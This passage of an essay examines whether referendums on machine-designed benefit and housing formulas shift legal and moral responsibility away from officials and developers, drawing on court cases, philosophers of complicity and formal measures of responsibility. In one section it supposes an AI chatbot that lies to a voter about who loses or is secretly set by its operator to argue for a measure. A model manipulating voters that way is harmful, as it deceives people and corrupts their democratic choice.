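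*Eastlake* also bears on whether a referendum can repair an unlawful delegation. Suppose the housing minister had no power to let a company set the points for public housing, but voters later enacted the same points in a valid and binding vote. From then on, the rule would rest on the voters' authority, so the minister's lack of power would no longer undermine it. Families who had lost places before the vote could still argue that the points were unlawful at the time.

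### Binding and advisory votes

A binding vote makes law. Under the Colorado Constitution, for example, a measure becomes law when a majority approves it, and the governor cannot veto it. An advisory vote only shows politicians what the public wants, so whoever then makes the rule needs separate legal authority and has to defend the rule as their own.

Two votes can both be called referendums and have different legal effects. In 2011 British voters decided whether to change the way they elect members of parliament. The statute for that referendum required a minister to bring the new system into force if they voted yes, but they voted no. The statute for the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union specified no legal consequence. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court held that the result, though politically very important, had not changed the law, and that ministers needed an act of parliament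 before they could begin the withdrawal.

An inquiry should therefore read the statute that authorised the referendum before accepting a minister's claim that the voters decided. If the vote was advisory, the minister or parliament still chose to adopt the rule. Political pressure to respect the result may explain that choice but does not transfer legal responsibility for it.

### A vote on the formula or only on the principle

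Voters can approve every number in a rule, or only a general aim, leaving the numbers to others. This distinction was important in *Tangipa v. Newsom*. In November 2025, 64.4% of California's voters approved Proposition 50, which adopted a new congressional map likely to give Democrats five more seats. Paul Mitchell, a private consultant paid by Democratic groups, had drawn the map. Opponents sued, arguing that he had used race to draw 16 of the districts, which the Constitution generally forbids. They could not sue in federal court over a partisan motive.

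Two of the three judges rejected the request to block the map. In an opinion filed with the *Plaintiffs' Notice of Appeal* (2026), Judge Josephine Staton held that the voters' intent was decisive because they had enacted the map. She stressed that they had approved a particular map, which the official voter guide had shown them alongside the old one, and had not merely authorised the legislature to redraw the districts. To determine their intent, she looked at the text of the measure, the voter guide, both sides' campaign statements and the events that led to the vote. Nearly everything in them was about party advantage.

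Judge Kenneth Lee dissented. He thought it impossible to know what 11 million people had intended for one district out of 52, and considered the mapmaker's intent the best evidence. Mitchell had publicly said that the map would increase Latino voting power. Lee warned that if a referendum can "cleanse the sins of the state", politicians will hide an unlawful purpose and promote the measure for a more popular one.

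The decision was preliminary, and Staton acknowledged that the question seemed new. The US Supreme Court then declined, without giving reasons, to block the map, as Newsday (2026) reported. In March the challengers abandoned their appeal in a *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal of Appeal Pursuant to Supreme Court Rule 18.5* (2026). Other courts may well disagree with the majority.

Staton considered it highly implausible that a measure's drafters could hide a racial purpose from their opponents throughout a campaign. That is a fair answer for a map, which opponents can compare with census figures, but it is less convincing for a machine-designed formula. A housing score, for example, might give points for years at the same address because its developer knew that this would push recent immigrants down the list. If neither side noticed, nothing in the campaign would reveal the purpose, and a claim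 of intentional discrimination would probably fail under Staton's approach. Lee's approach would let a court examine the developer's emails. Neither approach would help much if the system had found the pattern itself and nobody had intended the effect, so the injured families would need a law that prohibits discriminatory effects.

The two distinctions combine as follows.

| | Voters see the full formula | Voters see only a principle |
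|---|---|---|
| Binding vote | The voters enact the formula, and a court may look mainly at their purposes | The voters grant a power, and whoever chooses the numbers has to stay within it |
| Advisory vote | The minister or legislature makes the rule, with evidence that the public wanted this version | The minister or legislature makes the rule, with no evidence that the public wanted these numbers |

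Some machine-designed rules fit poorly into the first column. A voter guide can print a table of tax rates, but a scheme like DeepMind's exists only as a trained neural network, with no formula to print. A ballot measure could adopt the network by reference, as Proposition 50 adopted a map from a separate bill. But Staton relied on everyone having been able to review and criticise the map, and a government would have trouble making the same argument about a network that voters could not read.

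### What is left of a claim against officials and developers

Voters owe no damages for how they voted, so an injured person who wants money has to seek it from the state, its officials or the developer. Winning a case against the rule may not bring any money. In *Lucas*, for example, voters sued officials only in their official capacities and wanted a fair plan for electing the legislature.

A valid vote makes it harder to sue officials personally. American legislators already have absolute immunity from damages for passing laws, and this would normally cover a decision to put a formula on the ballot. Officials who only apply the formula have a nearly ideal case for qualified immunity, because they can say that the public had just enacted it and no court had ruled against it. If a court later struck the formula down, a vendor that had run it would also have a stronger good-faith defence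 than FAST Enterprises had in Michigan.

The vote gives much less protection to someone who carries out the rule badly. If Arkansas's voters had approved the home-care formula, the software that mishandled diabetes would still have departed from it. The vendor would be just as responsible, and the state could still enforce any promises in its contract.

The outcome is harder to predict when the defect lies in the formula that voters approved. The developer will argue that the voters' free choice, not its advice, caused the harm. That argument is stronger than it was for CSG, because Michigan's agency hired CSG for its expertise and voters have not hired the developer. Staton also refused to treat voters as dupes of the people who wrote the measure, but she was deciding whose intent counted, not who caused a loss. The argument should succeed for losses that the ballot materials plainly disclosed,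 but fail for a defect that the developer knew about and kept from everyone, since the voters made no choice about it.

Officials who mislead voters can lose the protection of the vote. In 2016 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a proposal to end a tax penalty on married couples, after the government told them that about 80,000 two-income couples paid it. The real figure was about 454,000. In 2019 the Federal Supreme Court annulled the result, the first time it had done so for a nationwide vote. American courts are more reluctant to police what people say in campaigns, partly because the First Amendment protects political speech and partly because they expect opponents to correct false claims. Opponents can do that only if they have the figures. An official who withheld a table showing that sick people would get nothing has therefore weakened the best argument for leaving the result alone. Annulling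 the vote, however, would not compensate those people for what they lost.

Getting an explanation from the designer may also be difficult. According to Lee, Mitchell refused to appear before the court to explain how he had drawn the map, and claimed legislative privilege, which shields lawmakers and sometimes their helpers from questions about their work. A developer whose formula went through a legislature to the ballot might do the same.

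## Whether voters who approved the rule share the blame

A court can strike down a rule without deciding whether the people who voted for it did anything wrong. But a minister who says "the public chose this" is making a moral claim as well as a legal one. The claim may rest on consent (people who agreed to a rule can't complain about it), authorisation (the government acted in the voters' name) or complicity (every yes vote helped the rule pass).

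Suppose a state's voters approve a machine-designed benefit formula by 60% to 40%. It pays more to people who work longer hours and nothing to people too ill to work. A year later, four people become too ill to work and get nothing. Ruth voted for the formula and Omar voted against it. Lena could have voted but stayed home, and Sam was 17 and had no vote. Anyone who wants to blame "the voters" has to explain whether each of these four shares the blame.

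### Consent

A patient who agrees to a risky operation can't complain that the surgeon took the risk. This is true only if she agreed herself, knew the risk and could have refused.

Omar refused, and nobody asked Sam. The formula would have covered Lena whatever she did on polling day, so her silence doesn't show that she consented. All three kept living in the state, but David Hume argued in 1748 that staying isn't the same as consenting. He compared people who stay to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. A referendum settles a disagreement without making the losers agree, and for a similar reason the US Supreme Court held in *Lucas* that a majority can't give up another person's right to an equal vote.

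Ruth's case is harder. If the official voter guide told her plainly that people too ill to work would get nothing, she accepted that risk when she voted for the rule. She can't accuse the government of deceiving her, although she can still argue that a decent state supports people who are ill. If the guide left this out, she agreed to a different formula from the one she got. In either case, she didn't agree to errors in applying the formula, so her vote wouldn't excuse faulty software that stopped payments to ill people who were still working.

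A well-informed voter's consent to the rule can weaken her complaint about her own loss, but it can't make her responsible for Omar's loss or excuse the officials for it.

### Authorisation

Someone who authorises a lawyer to sell her house has to accept the sale, even if she wasn't in the room. Governments can claim a similar authority from an election. *The Collective Responsibility of Democratic Publics* (Pasternak 2011) examines when that authority makes the public responsible for its government's policies. Pasternak defines support broadly, to include voting for a small party that is unlikely to oppose the government, and staying at home while knowing which party will probably win. On that view, an abstainer like Lena can share in authorising a government. Pasternak sets aside children and adults without a vote, so the article doesn't settle Sam's position.

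In a referendum, the voters make the decision and the government prepares it for them. This makes the minister and the developer more like a lawyer who drafts a contract for a client to sign. The contract binds the client, but the lawyer still answers for a clause she left out or a conflict of interest she hid.

Eric Beerbohm's *In Our Name* (2012) calls complicity the "professional hazard" of democratic citizenship. According to Melissa Schwartzberg's review of the book, Beerbohm regards citizens as equal coauthors of the law as well as its subjects. When their representatives act unjustly, citizens are usually accessories, because they helped put someone in power without choosing the wrong itself. People who deliberately bring about an injustice together are "coprincipals", which is worse. Beerbohm thinks citizens run a greater risk of becoming coprincipals when they make laws through ballot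 initiatives.

At an ordinary election Ruth would have had to guess what her representative might do over several years, but here she had one formula in front of her. She is therefore closer to being its author than she would be if a legislature had passed it. But she could only accept or reject the formula, not change its numbers, so she had much less influence over it than the people who set the system's objective.

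On Beerbohm's account, Omar still bears some responsibility. He did not cause the injustice, but he supports and benefits from the institutions that produced it. Citizens can't escape responsibility by refusing to vote or staying ignorant. They have a duty to work out what they think justice requires, and to protest when the state violates it. It seems fair to ask Omar to speak up for others whom the formula left out, but it would be strange to blame him for losing his own benefit. Schwartzberg worries that such concern about complicity could encourage people to focus on avoiding blame themselves, and would have liked more about institutions. An inquiry has a practical reason to share that preference, since it can recommend a better ballot procedure but can't reform each voter's conscience.

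In *Not in Their Name* (2019), Holly Lawford-Smith argues that ordinary citizens are not culpable for what their state does. She says the state consists of the branches of government and the people who work for them, roughly 300,000 people in Australia's case. Other citizens live under the state and fund it, but they are not part of the group that acts. She would blame state employees in proportion to their role and influence, so the head of an agency would bear far more blame than a clerk.

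One of her reasons applies directly to referendums. A group can be a moral agent only if it can keep its decisions consistent, and an electorate that decides by majority vote often can't. Suppose a state would have to borrow to both raise benefits and cut taxes, and its voters fall into three equal groups.

| Voters | Raise benefits? | Cut taxes? | Borrow more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
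| Group B | Yes | No | No |
| Group C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group's views are consistent, but the three majority positions contradict each other. If the government then cuts home care to balance the budget, it can't truthfully say that voters chose the cut.

The argument is a better defense of the electorate as a body than of Ruth. Lawford-Smith also relies on the fact that citizens usually share only vague goals, such as maintaining the rule of law, but people who vote for a printed formula share a much more definite aim. Ruth is also an agent who can be blamed for her own vote, even if the electorate isn't an agent that can be blamed.

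In *Responsibility for States' Actions* (2017), Collins and Lawford-Smith discuss philosopher Margaret Gilbert's rival view that citizens commit themselves to one another through habits such as voting and paying taxes. They point out that habits may not be enough, since a person can go on several dates with someone and still be surprised to hear that they are a couple. Gilbert also holds that a group's culpability need not pass to each member, so even her view would not show that Omar is to blame.

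### Complicity

The complicity argument rests on what each person contributed, so it does not require the electorate to be an agent. One vote hardly ever decides a referendum, which makes the contribution look trivial. Beerbohm replies in *In Our Name* that a vote still changes the final count, and that the size of a win can affect whether a leader claims a mandate. Officials may find it easier to dismiss complaints about the benefit formula after a 60% vote than after a 50.1% vote.

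The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks that nobody has to vote, but that people who do owe it to others to be "adequately rational, unbiased, just, and informed", in a passage quoted by Econlib. Similarly, nobody has to become a surgeon, but a surgeon has to be competent. Brennan bases this duty on what he calls the Clean Hands Principle, which Eli Dourado explains in *The ethics of not voting*. Under this principle, people shouldn't take part in a collectively harmful activity when they can easily refrain. Not voting is easy, so a person who votes for a harmful rule without good reason is at fault even if the rule would have passed anyway.

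On this view, Ruth did wrong if she voted yes without finding out what the formula did, but not if she studied it carefully and made a reasonable mistake. One objection is that people disagree about which policies are unjust, so a charge of bad voting may only mean that the accuser disagrees with the voter. This objection is serious if the charge concerns how progressive a tax should be, but less so if the voter never looked at the formula.

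Brennan would approve of Lena staying home if she didn't understand the formula, but Beerbohm would not accept that as a way to avoid responsibility. If she couldn't tell what the formula would do, abstaining was sensible, although voting no would have been just as cautious if the existing rule was tolerable. If she knew that ill people would lose everything and didn't bother to vote, she deserves some criticism for not helping, but she still didn't add to the majority, and neither did Omar or Sam. Ruth did, which makes her both a contributor to the harm and one of its victims.

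The secret ballot makes this hard to act on, because an inquiry can't find out how Ruth or Omar voted. Sherman Clark, in *Ennobling Direct Democracy* (2007), objects that secret voting on ballot measures lets people exercise power over others "while hiding behind a curtain". He suggests that they should vote openly, as legislators do, and stand behind their decisions. His concern is the character of citizens who never have to own up to what they do to their neighbours, and he does not claim that open voting would produce better laws.

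An open vote would let Sam ask Ruth why she thought he should get nothing. It would also let employers and landlords see how their workers and tenants had voted. Clark accepts that threats and bribery are real risks and leaves citizens to weigh them. The risks seem too high for a benefit formula, because many of the people most affected depend on someone else for work, housing or care. A yes vote cast under pressure would also be poor evidence that the voter approved of the rule.

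### What voters would have to know

How much a yes voter is to blame depends on what she knew or could easily have learned. Collins and Lawford-Smith discuss several possible excuses for causing harm. One is that the person didn't know about the harm, if a reasonable person wouldn't have known either. Another is that she didn't intend it, although that is a weak excuse if she acted recklessly.

For their approval to count, voters need the facts that would change a reasonable person's mind. They don't need to understand the machine that produced the formula, just as a patient can consent to surgery without knowing how to perform it.

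| What voters need to know | What an honest voter guide would tell them |
|---|---|
| Who loses, and how much | About 10,000 people too ill to work will each lose $6,000 a year |
| What the designers aimed for | The system scored formulas on hours worked and ignored health |
| What the alternatives are | Exempting ill people would cost $60 million a year |
| What the tests left out | Nobody in the simulated population was ill |
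| Who can change the formula later | The agency can adjust the rates every year without another vote |

If the first of these facts was on the front page of the guide, Ruth can't plead ignorance. If it was on page 140 of a technical annex, almost nobody would have found it, and the official who put it there must have known that. If the developer never tested the formula on ill people, neither the guide nor the campaign could have given the figure. Ruth might still have asked what would happen to people who couldn't work, which takes no technical knowledge to ask. But it was the job of the developer and the officials to ask that question, and they had much more time to do it.

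The Center for Effective Government, at the University of Chicago, concludes that most of the evidence on direct democracy doesn't support the common fear that voters can't handle such decisions. However, voters in an ordinary campaign can rely on opponents to work out who loses and tell everyone else. Opponents of a machine-designed formula may not be able to do that unless the government lets them use the simulation. If they can't, voters who followed a trusted charity's advice would have made a reasonable choice on bad information.

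*In Our Name* sets a higher standard, since Beerbohm doesn't think citizens can meet their duty by relying on cues and shortcuts. He accepts that they can test their views through private conversations or by reading arguments they disagree with. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* puts more of the burden on political parties. If parties offer sound proposals, voters can easily be competent enough. The same reasoning applies to whoever proposes a machine-designed rule. A government that wants voters to share responsibility for a formula should let independent experts run it on cases they choose, and publish the results before the vote.

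### Whether approval was free

A voter may know the main facts and still have decided under improper influence. Suppose Ruth discussed the formula with an AI chatbot before she voted.

A voter isn't excused just because a chatbot persuaded her to support the rule. If it gave her accurate reasons and she found them convincing, she is still responsible for her vote. She would have a partial excuse if the chatbot had lied to her about who would lose money, or had pretended to be a neighbour. She would also have one if its operator had secretly set it to argue for the rule, because she could not have known to discount what it told her.

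Secret influence of this kind could decide a close referendum by moving just one voter in a hundred from no to yes, which could raise support from 49.5% to 50.5%. The government could then no longer rely on the result as evidence of what the public wanted. But almost everyone who voted yes would have done so anyway, so very few of them could use the chatbot as an excuse.

### A formula that designers built to win votes

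Koster and colleagues trained their DeepMind scheme to win votes, so the majorities it won are weaker evidence that it was good. A calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose half of all proposed formulas are good, and voters approve 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved formula is good is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, up from 50% before the vote. If designers tune every formula for popularity, so that voters approve 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones, approval raises the chance only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.9), or about 51%.

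The tuning may also appeal to the wrong motives. In the DeepMind simulation, a player's vote depended on how much she would gain. Brennan and Beerbohm both expect voters to think about justice as well. If people vote only on their own payments, a system can win by giving many people a little and taking a great deal from a few. A formula that gave $10 a month to 900,000 people and took $900 a month from 10,000 others could win by 90 to one, even though the gains and losses would cancel out at $9 million a month.

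Popularity has some value, because people have a reason to prefer living under rules that most of them accept. Real voters also often care about more than their own income. The players in the DeepMind experiment had tried both schemes before they voted, which most referendum voters cannot do.

Officials still have to test a formula of this kind even if it wins a vote. They should also tell voters that its designers aimed for popularity, because otherwise people may take a large lead in the polls as a sign that experts had found the formula fair.

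### Who pays without being blamed

Whoever is to blame, ill people who each lost $6,000 need the money back. Compensating all 10,000 of them for one year would cost the state $60 million, or $60 per taxpayer if a million taxpayers paid equal shares. Omar would pay for a formula he opposed, and Sam would pay once he started work.

This seems unfair if the $60 is a punishment, but the political theorist Anna Stilz separates blame from "task responsibility", a duty to put something right. She argues that citizens of a democratic state have a duty to repair its unjust harms because the state acts with their authority. This authority doesn't depend on how each person voted, so Omar can owe a share without having done anything wrong.

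*Collective Responsibility for Unjust Wars* (2012) contends that Stilz's argument works only when a state's act was unjustified but excusable, and that her main example, the 2003 invasion of Iraq, doesn't qualify. An honest mistake in a benefit formula might qualify, but a formula whose effects officials had concealed probably would not. The victims treated worst would then be the hardest to compensate on this basis. Uwe Steinhoff, in *Two Failed Accounts of Citizen Responsibility for State Action*, argues that, on Stilz's premises, the argument is redundant unless the state leaves citizens to decide whether to compensate the victims. If Steinhoff is right, the argument adds little to Omar's obligations, since a state would normally raise the $60 through taxes he already has to pay.

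Pasternak developed a different argument in the 2021 book *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*. Stephanie Collins's review describes its central idea as "genuinely intentional citizenship". A person is an intentional citizen in this sense if she knowingly takes part in the state, for example by obeying its laws and paying taxes, and would do so even if she could stop without unreasonable hardship. Pasternak compares joining a collective activity to placing a bet. People who take part give up full control over what the others do. They expect some of the credit if things go well, so they should bear some of the burden if things go badly.

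Collins doubts that comparison, because people usually act together to control something that none of them could control alone. She also points out that many people do not take part willingly in the required sense. Pasternak accepts that this may be true of members of oppressed minorities and some national minorities. Families whom an earlier algorithm wrongly labelled as fraudsters might also have good reason not to see themselves as willing partners in the state.

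For a domestic rule, we may not need to settle the dispute, because Pasternak turns to intentional citizenship only when five other ways of dividing the costs don't apply. The state should first charge people according to their blame if that is practical. It isn't practical for voters when the ballot is secret, though it may be for a developer or an official. Another option is to charge those who benefited, such as people who received higher payments under the formula. Pasternak also thinks fellow citizens have special obligations to one another, which can justify sharing the costs equally when a state has wronged its own residents. That would apply to Ruth, Omar, Lena and Sam without anyone having to ask how they voted.

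How the state raises the money also matters. Collins notes that cuts in public spending fall hardest on people who use public services. If a government closed clinics to find the $60 million, it would be funding ill people's compensation by cutting their own care.

### Whether the vote excuses anyone else

Even if Ruth deserves some blame, the minister doesn't necessarily deserve less, because blame isn't a fixed amount that people divide between them. Someone who helps a thief carry stolen goods also does wrong, but the thief remains just as guilty. If a developer hid a test showing that ill people would get nothing, and an official signed the formula without asking about them, a later vote can't change what they knew or failed to ask.

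But a proposer who told voters everything and could not control the result has a real excuse. Suppose the minister published the losses in plain language, let opponents run the simulation, and put two versions on the ballot, one with an exemption for illness and one without. She recommended the exemption, but the law required her to apply whichever version won, and voters chose the one without it to save the $60 million. Most of the blame for excluding ill people should fall on those who knowingly voted to do so, even though nobody can name them. An official whom the law obliges to put a citizens' initiative on the ballot has an even better excuse, because she never chose to offer the harsh version.

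The voters' approval excuses the minister only for the choice they made. She still answers for errors in the software and for how the agency treats applicants. She also regains some control after the vote, since she can report the harm and propose an amendment. If she was free to leave the harsh version off the ballot, she has to explain why she offered it, even if she warned voters about the harm, because warning a healthy majority that an ill minority will lose its income does not protect the minority.

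The minister's reason for calling the vote matters too. She may hold a referendum because she thinks the public should decide how much to spend on benefits, or because she wants the harsh formula, expects it to win and would rather not be the person who imposed it. In the second case she gave up control on purpose, and cabinet papers or messages to her advisers may show that.

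## Dividing responsibility among the parties

An inquiry that finds fault with a developer, an official and the voters still has to compare their responsibility. Computer scientists have devised two formal measures that can help. Degree of responsibility measures how close a party came to deciding the outcome alone. A party has counterfactual responsibility if it could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did.

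The invented benefit formula discussed earlier is defective because it pays nothing to people too ill to work. In this example, a developer proposed the formula, and an official approved it but could have refused. It then needed a majority of 100,000 voters and passed by 60,000 to 40,000.

### How close each party came to deciding

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start with an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. He would also have won by 10 to 1, so no single vote made a difference, and a simple test of cause and effect would imply that no voter caused his victory. Chockler and Halpern instead count how many other things would have to change before one person's choice decided the result:

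degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides to make the count 6–5, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, k is 0 and each of the six people who voted for him scores 1, while the five who voted against him score 0.

In the benefit case, the formula would have harmed nobody if the developer had not proposed it or if the official had refused it, so each of them scores 1. The formula received 60,000 yes votes and needed 50,001, so 9,999 other yes voters would have to switch before any one yes voter's choice decided the referendum. Each yes voter scores 1/10,000. People who voted no score 0.

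The voters' scores depend heavily on the margin.

| Result | Other yes voters who must switch first | Score of each yes voter | Sum of the yes voters' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,001 to 49,999 | 0 | 1 | 50,001 |
| 60,000 to 40,000 | 9,999 | 1/10,000 | 6 |
| 90,000 to 10,000 | 39,999 | 1/40,000 | 2.25 |

The developer and the official score 1 in every row. A landslide therefore lowers each voter's score but gives the professionals no excuse.

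A score of 1 means that the outcome depended on that party's choice. Several parties can score 1 at once, so the scores are not shares of responsibility. In the 60,000 to 40,000 vote, they add up to 8 with the developer and the official included. Dividing each score by that total would not produce sensible shares either, because the developer would bear an eighth of the responsibility after this vote but only 1/50,003 after the narrowest possible win, for the same conduct.

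A citizen who could have voted but stayed at home also gets a score. Her no vote would have blocked the formula only if 10,000 yes voters had acted differently, 9,999 by voting no and one by staying at home, making the count 50,000 to 49,999 before her vote. Her score is 1/10,001, almost the same as a yes voter's. The scores therefore barely reflect the moral difference many people see between voting for a harmful rule and failing to vote against it.

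Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. The only voter in a 1–0 election scores 1, and so does each winning voter in a 100–99 election, although those hundred people may feel that they share the responsibility. They mention that the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, could be used instead. If the parties join one at a time, each party's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which its joining completes a winning combination. Under the rules of the benefit case, the developer and the official would get about 3/8 each, and the 100,000 voters about 1/4 between them. These shares sum to one, but they reflect only the power that the rules give each party, so someone who voted no gets as large a share as someone who voted yes.

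Requiring the shares to make up a whole can create problems. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) considers systems of accountability that must allocate all of the responsibility for an outcome without giving anyone more than they could foresee. It proves that, in its model, no system can meet these requirements and two other basic conditions once AI agents are autonomous enough and influence people who influence them in turn. The benefit case has no such feedback loop, because the formula stays fixed after the vote. A formula that an AI system kept adjusting in response to officials' decisions might have one.

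### Allowing for what each party believed

The official scores 1 whether she knew about the defect or had no reason to suspect it. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a second number, the degree of blame. This is the party's expected degree of responsibility across the situations the party thought possible before acting.

Chockler and Halpern's "Responsibility and Blame" uses a firing squad to illustrate the difference between the two. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because each thought there was a one in ten chance that his rifle was the loaded one.

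Suppose the official saw a 20% chance that the formula was defective and assumed that voters would pass it. Her degree of blame is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0, or 0.2. If she thought voters were only 50% likely to pass it, her degree of blame falls to 0.1. It is strange that she is less to blame for relying on the public to catch an error she herself suspected.

A yes voter who also saw a 20% chance of a defect, and correctly predicted the result, has a degree of blame of 0.2 × 1/10,000, or 1/50,000. If she had expected the formula to pass by the narrowest possible margin, her degree of blame would be 0.2, the same as the official's.

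The answer also depends on whose beliefs the investigator uses. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. If the investigator uses the doctor's own beliefs, his degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could argue that his degree of blame is high because the danger was well documented and he should have checked the patient's blood pressure.

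Similarly, if the official could have found the defect by calculating one ill person's payment, her degree of blame is 1 when an investigator judges her by what she should have known. It rises from 0.2 only because she did not make that check. The formula for blame does not determine which checks a competent official or developer would have made, so the inquiry has to decide that first.

### How the investigator describes the case

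Even the first set of scores depends on what the investigator includes. Suppose the minister was ready to overrule the official if she refused the formula. An investigator who takes this into account might conclude that the harm did not depend on the official's approval.

Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar puzzle. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. Suzy scores 1 if the investigator may imagine that she doesn't throw and Billy's rock still doesn't hit the bottle. If Billy never misses, that scenario may seem too unrealistic to consider. The investigator then has to imagine that Billy doesn't throw either, and this extra change lowers Suzy's score to 1/2.

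By the same reasoning, the official who faced an overbearing minister scores either 1 or 1/2, depending on how the case is modelled. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that there may be no single right model of a case. He sees this as an advantage because it makes people argue about which model fits the facts better, as lawyers already do. That is reasonable as long as the inquiry publishes its model along with the scores, because an official who sees only "1/2" has no way to dispute it.

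Chockler reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. This supports the idea that a person is more responsible when fewer other changes would have made her choice decisive, but it doesn't show that a score of 1/2 is exactly half as bad as a score of 1.

### Who could have blocked the formula

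Counterfactual responsibility is a yes-or-no judgment rather than a score. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines a party as responsible for a bad outcome if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the parties acting at the same time or later did. The idea comes from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed this principle and constructed examples in which it seems to fail.

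In one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. If both do, each is responsible, because it could have saved the fish by not polluting. This diffusion of responsibility lets each factory blame the other.

Responsibility is also spread among several parties in the benefit case. The developer could have withheld the formula, the official could have refused it, and the electorate could have voted it down.

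| Party | Could it have guaranteed that the formula failed? | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | 1 |
| Official | Yes | 1 |
| Electorate, treated as one body | Yes | 1 |
| One yes voter | No | 1/10,000 |
| One no voter | No | 0 |

No single voter could have guaranteed that the formula failed, because the others could have outvoted her. This is true even if it passes by 50,001 to 49,999, when each yes voter has a degree of responsibility of 1. A no from any of them would have changed the result, but she couldn't count on the others to vote as they did. If people voted openly, one after another, and the count stood at 50,000 to 49,999 in favor, the last voter could decide the result and would be responsible for the formula passing if she voted yes.

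Treating the electorate as one body can determine whether anyone is responsible for a harm. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, illustrate this with three factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste in one of two lakes, and a lake's fish die if two factories choose it. If the factories act in turn under separate owners, fish can die even though no owner could have guaranteed their survival. If one company owns the last two factories, it can always direct the waste to three different lakes, so it is responsible whenever fish die.

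But the company has managers who can give orders to both factories, while nobody can give orders to all 100,000 voters. The "yes" for the electorate in the table therefore means only that the voters could have blocked the formula if enough of them had acted together. Whether any of them is to blame is a separate moral question.

Mohsen and Naumov describe another measure of individual responsibility. In one example, three people vote by secret ballot on whether to kill a cat, and all vote to kill it. None of them could have saved it alone, yet most people would hold all three responsible. On the "best-effort" view, each is responsible because she did not vote to spare the cat, which was the most she could do to prevent the harm. In the benefit case, all 60,000 yes voters would be responsible by this measure, though only those who knew about the defect had a reason to see a no vote as the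 best effort.

Counterfactual responsibility is also harsh on people who could not have discovered a defect. The official could always have refused the formula, so she is responsible even if no test would have found anything wrong. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, partly address ignorance by holding a party responsible only if it knew how to prevent the outcome. In their example of drawing straws, Bob could have avoided the long straw by choosing the other one, but he didn't know which was which.

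This requirement doesn't help the official, since she knew that refusing would keep the formula out. It would help voters who had to choose between two formulas, one of them defective, if the developer had not told them which, because they could have avoided the harm only by luck.

### When nobody can guarantee repeal

Suppose complaints show that the formula is harming ill people, but repeal needs both a proposal from the official and a majority in a new referendum. The official proposes nothing, and the harm continues. She could not have guaranteed repeal, because voters might have rejected her proposal, and the voters could not have guaranteed it, because they had no proposal to vote on. Nobody is counterfactually responsible for keeping the formula, which creates a responsibility gap.

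Jiang and Naumov find the same gap in American clemency procedures. In many states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board refuses, the state executes the prisoner and a DNA test later proves him innocent. The board could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused. The governor had no power to overrule the board. Having the governor decide first would not remove the gap, because the board would then be powerless if the governor refused.

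The official still did something wrong. If she had proposed repeal, the electorate could have ended the harm, and would have been responsible if it chose not to. She could therefore have made sure that somebody was responsible. Mohsen and Naumov call a party in this position second-order responsible, a concept they credit to the logician Qi Shi. It describes well what is wrong with an official who keeps repeal of a harmful rule off the agenda.

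Her degree of responsibility depends on how people would have voted and how the investigator counts them, even though her own conduct is the same in each case. If a majority would have supported repeal, her failure to propose it decided the outcome and she scores 1. If repeal would have lost by 45,000 to 55,000, 5,001 opponents would have had to switch sides before her proposal mattered, so she scores 1/5,002. If the investigator instead treats those voters as one party, only one other change is needed and she scores 1/2.

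A government can close the gap in responsibility by giving one officer, such as an auditor, the power to suspend the formula immediately. The formula then stays in force only if she allows it, so she is responsible if the harm continues. She must be able to act alone, because if a minister has to agree first, or can lift the suspension the next day, it is again unclear who is responsible when she does nothing. She also needs complaints and payment data, or she will only be someone to blame for harm she couldn't detect. Letting one officer stop a rule that a majority chose is a real drawback, but suspension leaves the official and the voters free to decide what happens to the rule.

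### Whether one party has to be in control

Naumov and Tao study which procedures never leave a gap. They call a party a dictator at a given stage if, from there on, it can guarantee a yes or a no, whichever it chooses. In an "elected dictatorship", every path the decision can take includes a stage at which some party is a dictator, though not necessarily the same party on every path.

In one example, a university dean can decide a question or refer it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member could have guaranteed the result alone, but the dean could have decided either way at the start and so is responsible for whatever the committee decides. A minister who is free to adopt or reject a formula but sends it to a referendum is in the same position.

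A tie-breaking vote does not ensure that someone could always have guaranteed the opposite result. Suppose two senators vote and the vice president decides if they disagree. After a tie, the vice president alone determines the result, but if the senators agree, none of the three could have guaranteed a different one.

Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. The theorem holds when the decision has only two possible outcomes and everyone knows what has already happened. With a third outcome, such as postponing the decision, a procedure can avoid gaps without a dictator. When people lack information, a procedure has no gap if, on every path, some party at some stage knows how to secure a yes and how to secure a no, but some procedures avoid gaps without meeting that condition.

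The theorem also requires somebody to be responsible whichever way the decision goes. In the benefit case, no party could have guaranteed that the formula passed, so if the official refused it, that would count as a gap in responsibility. This gap matters if the formula was good and people needed it. A government that worries only about harm from a bad formula does not need a dictator, because one party with a reliable veto is enough. The officer who can suspend the formula has such a veto but cannot adopt or rewrite anything.

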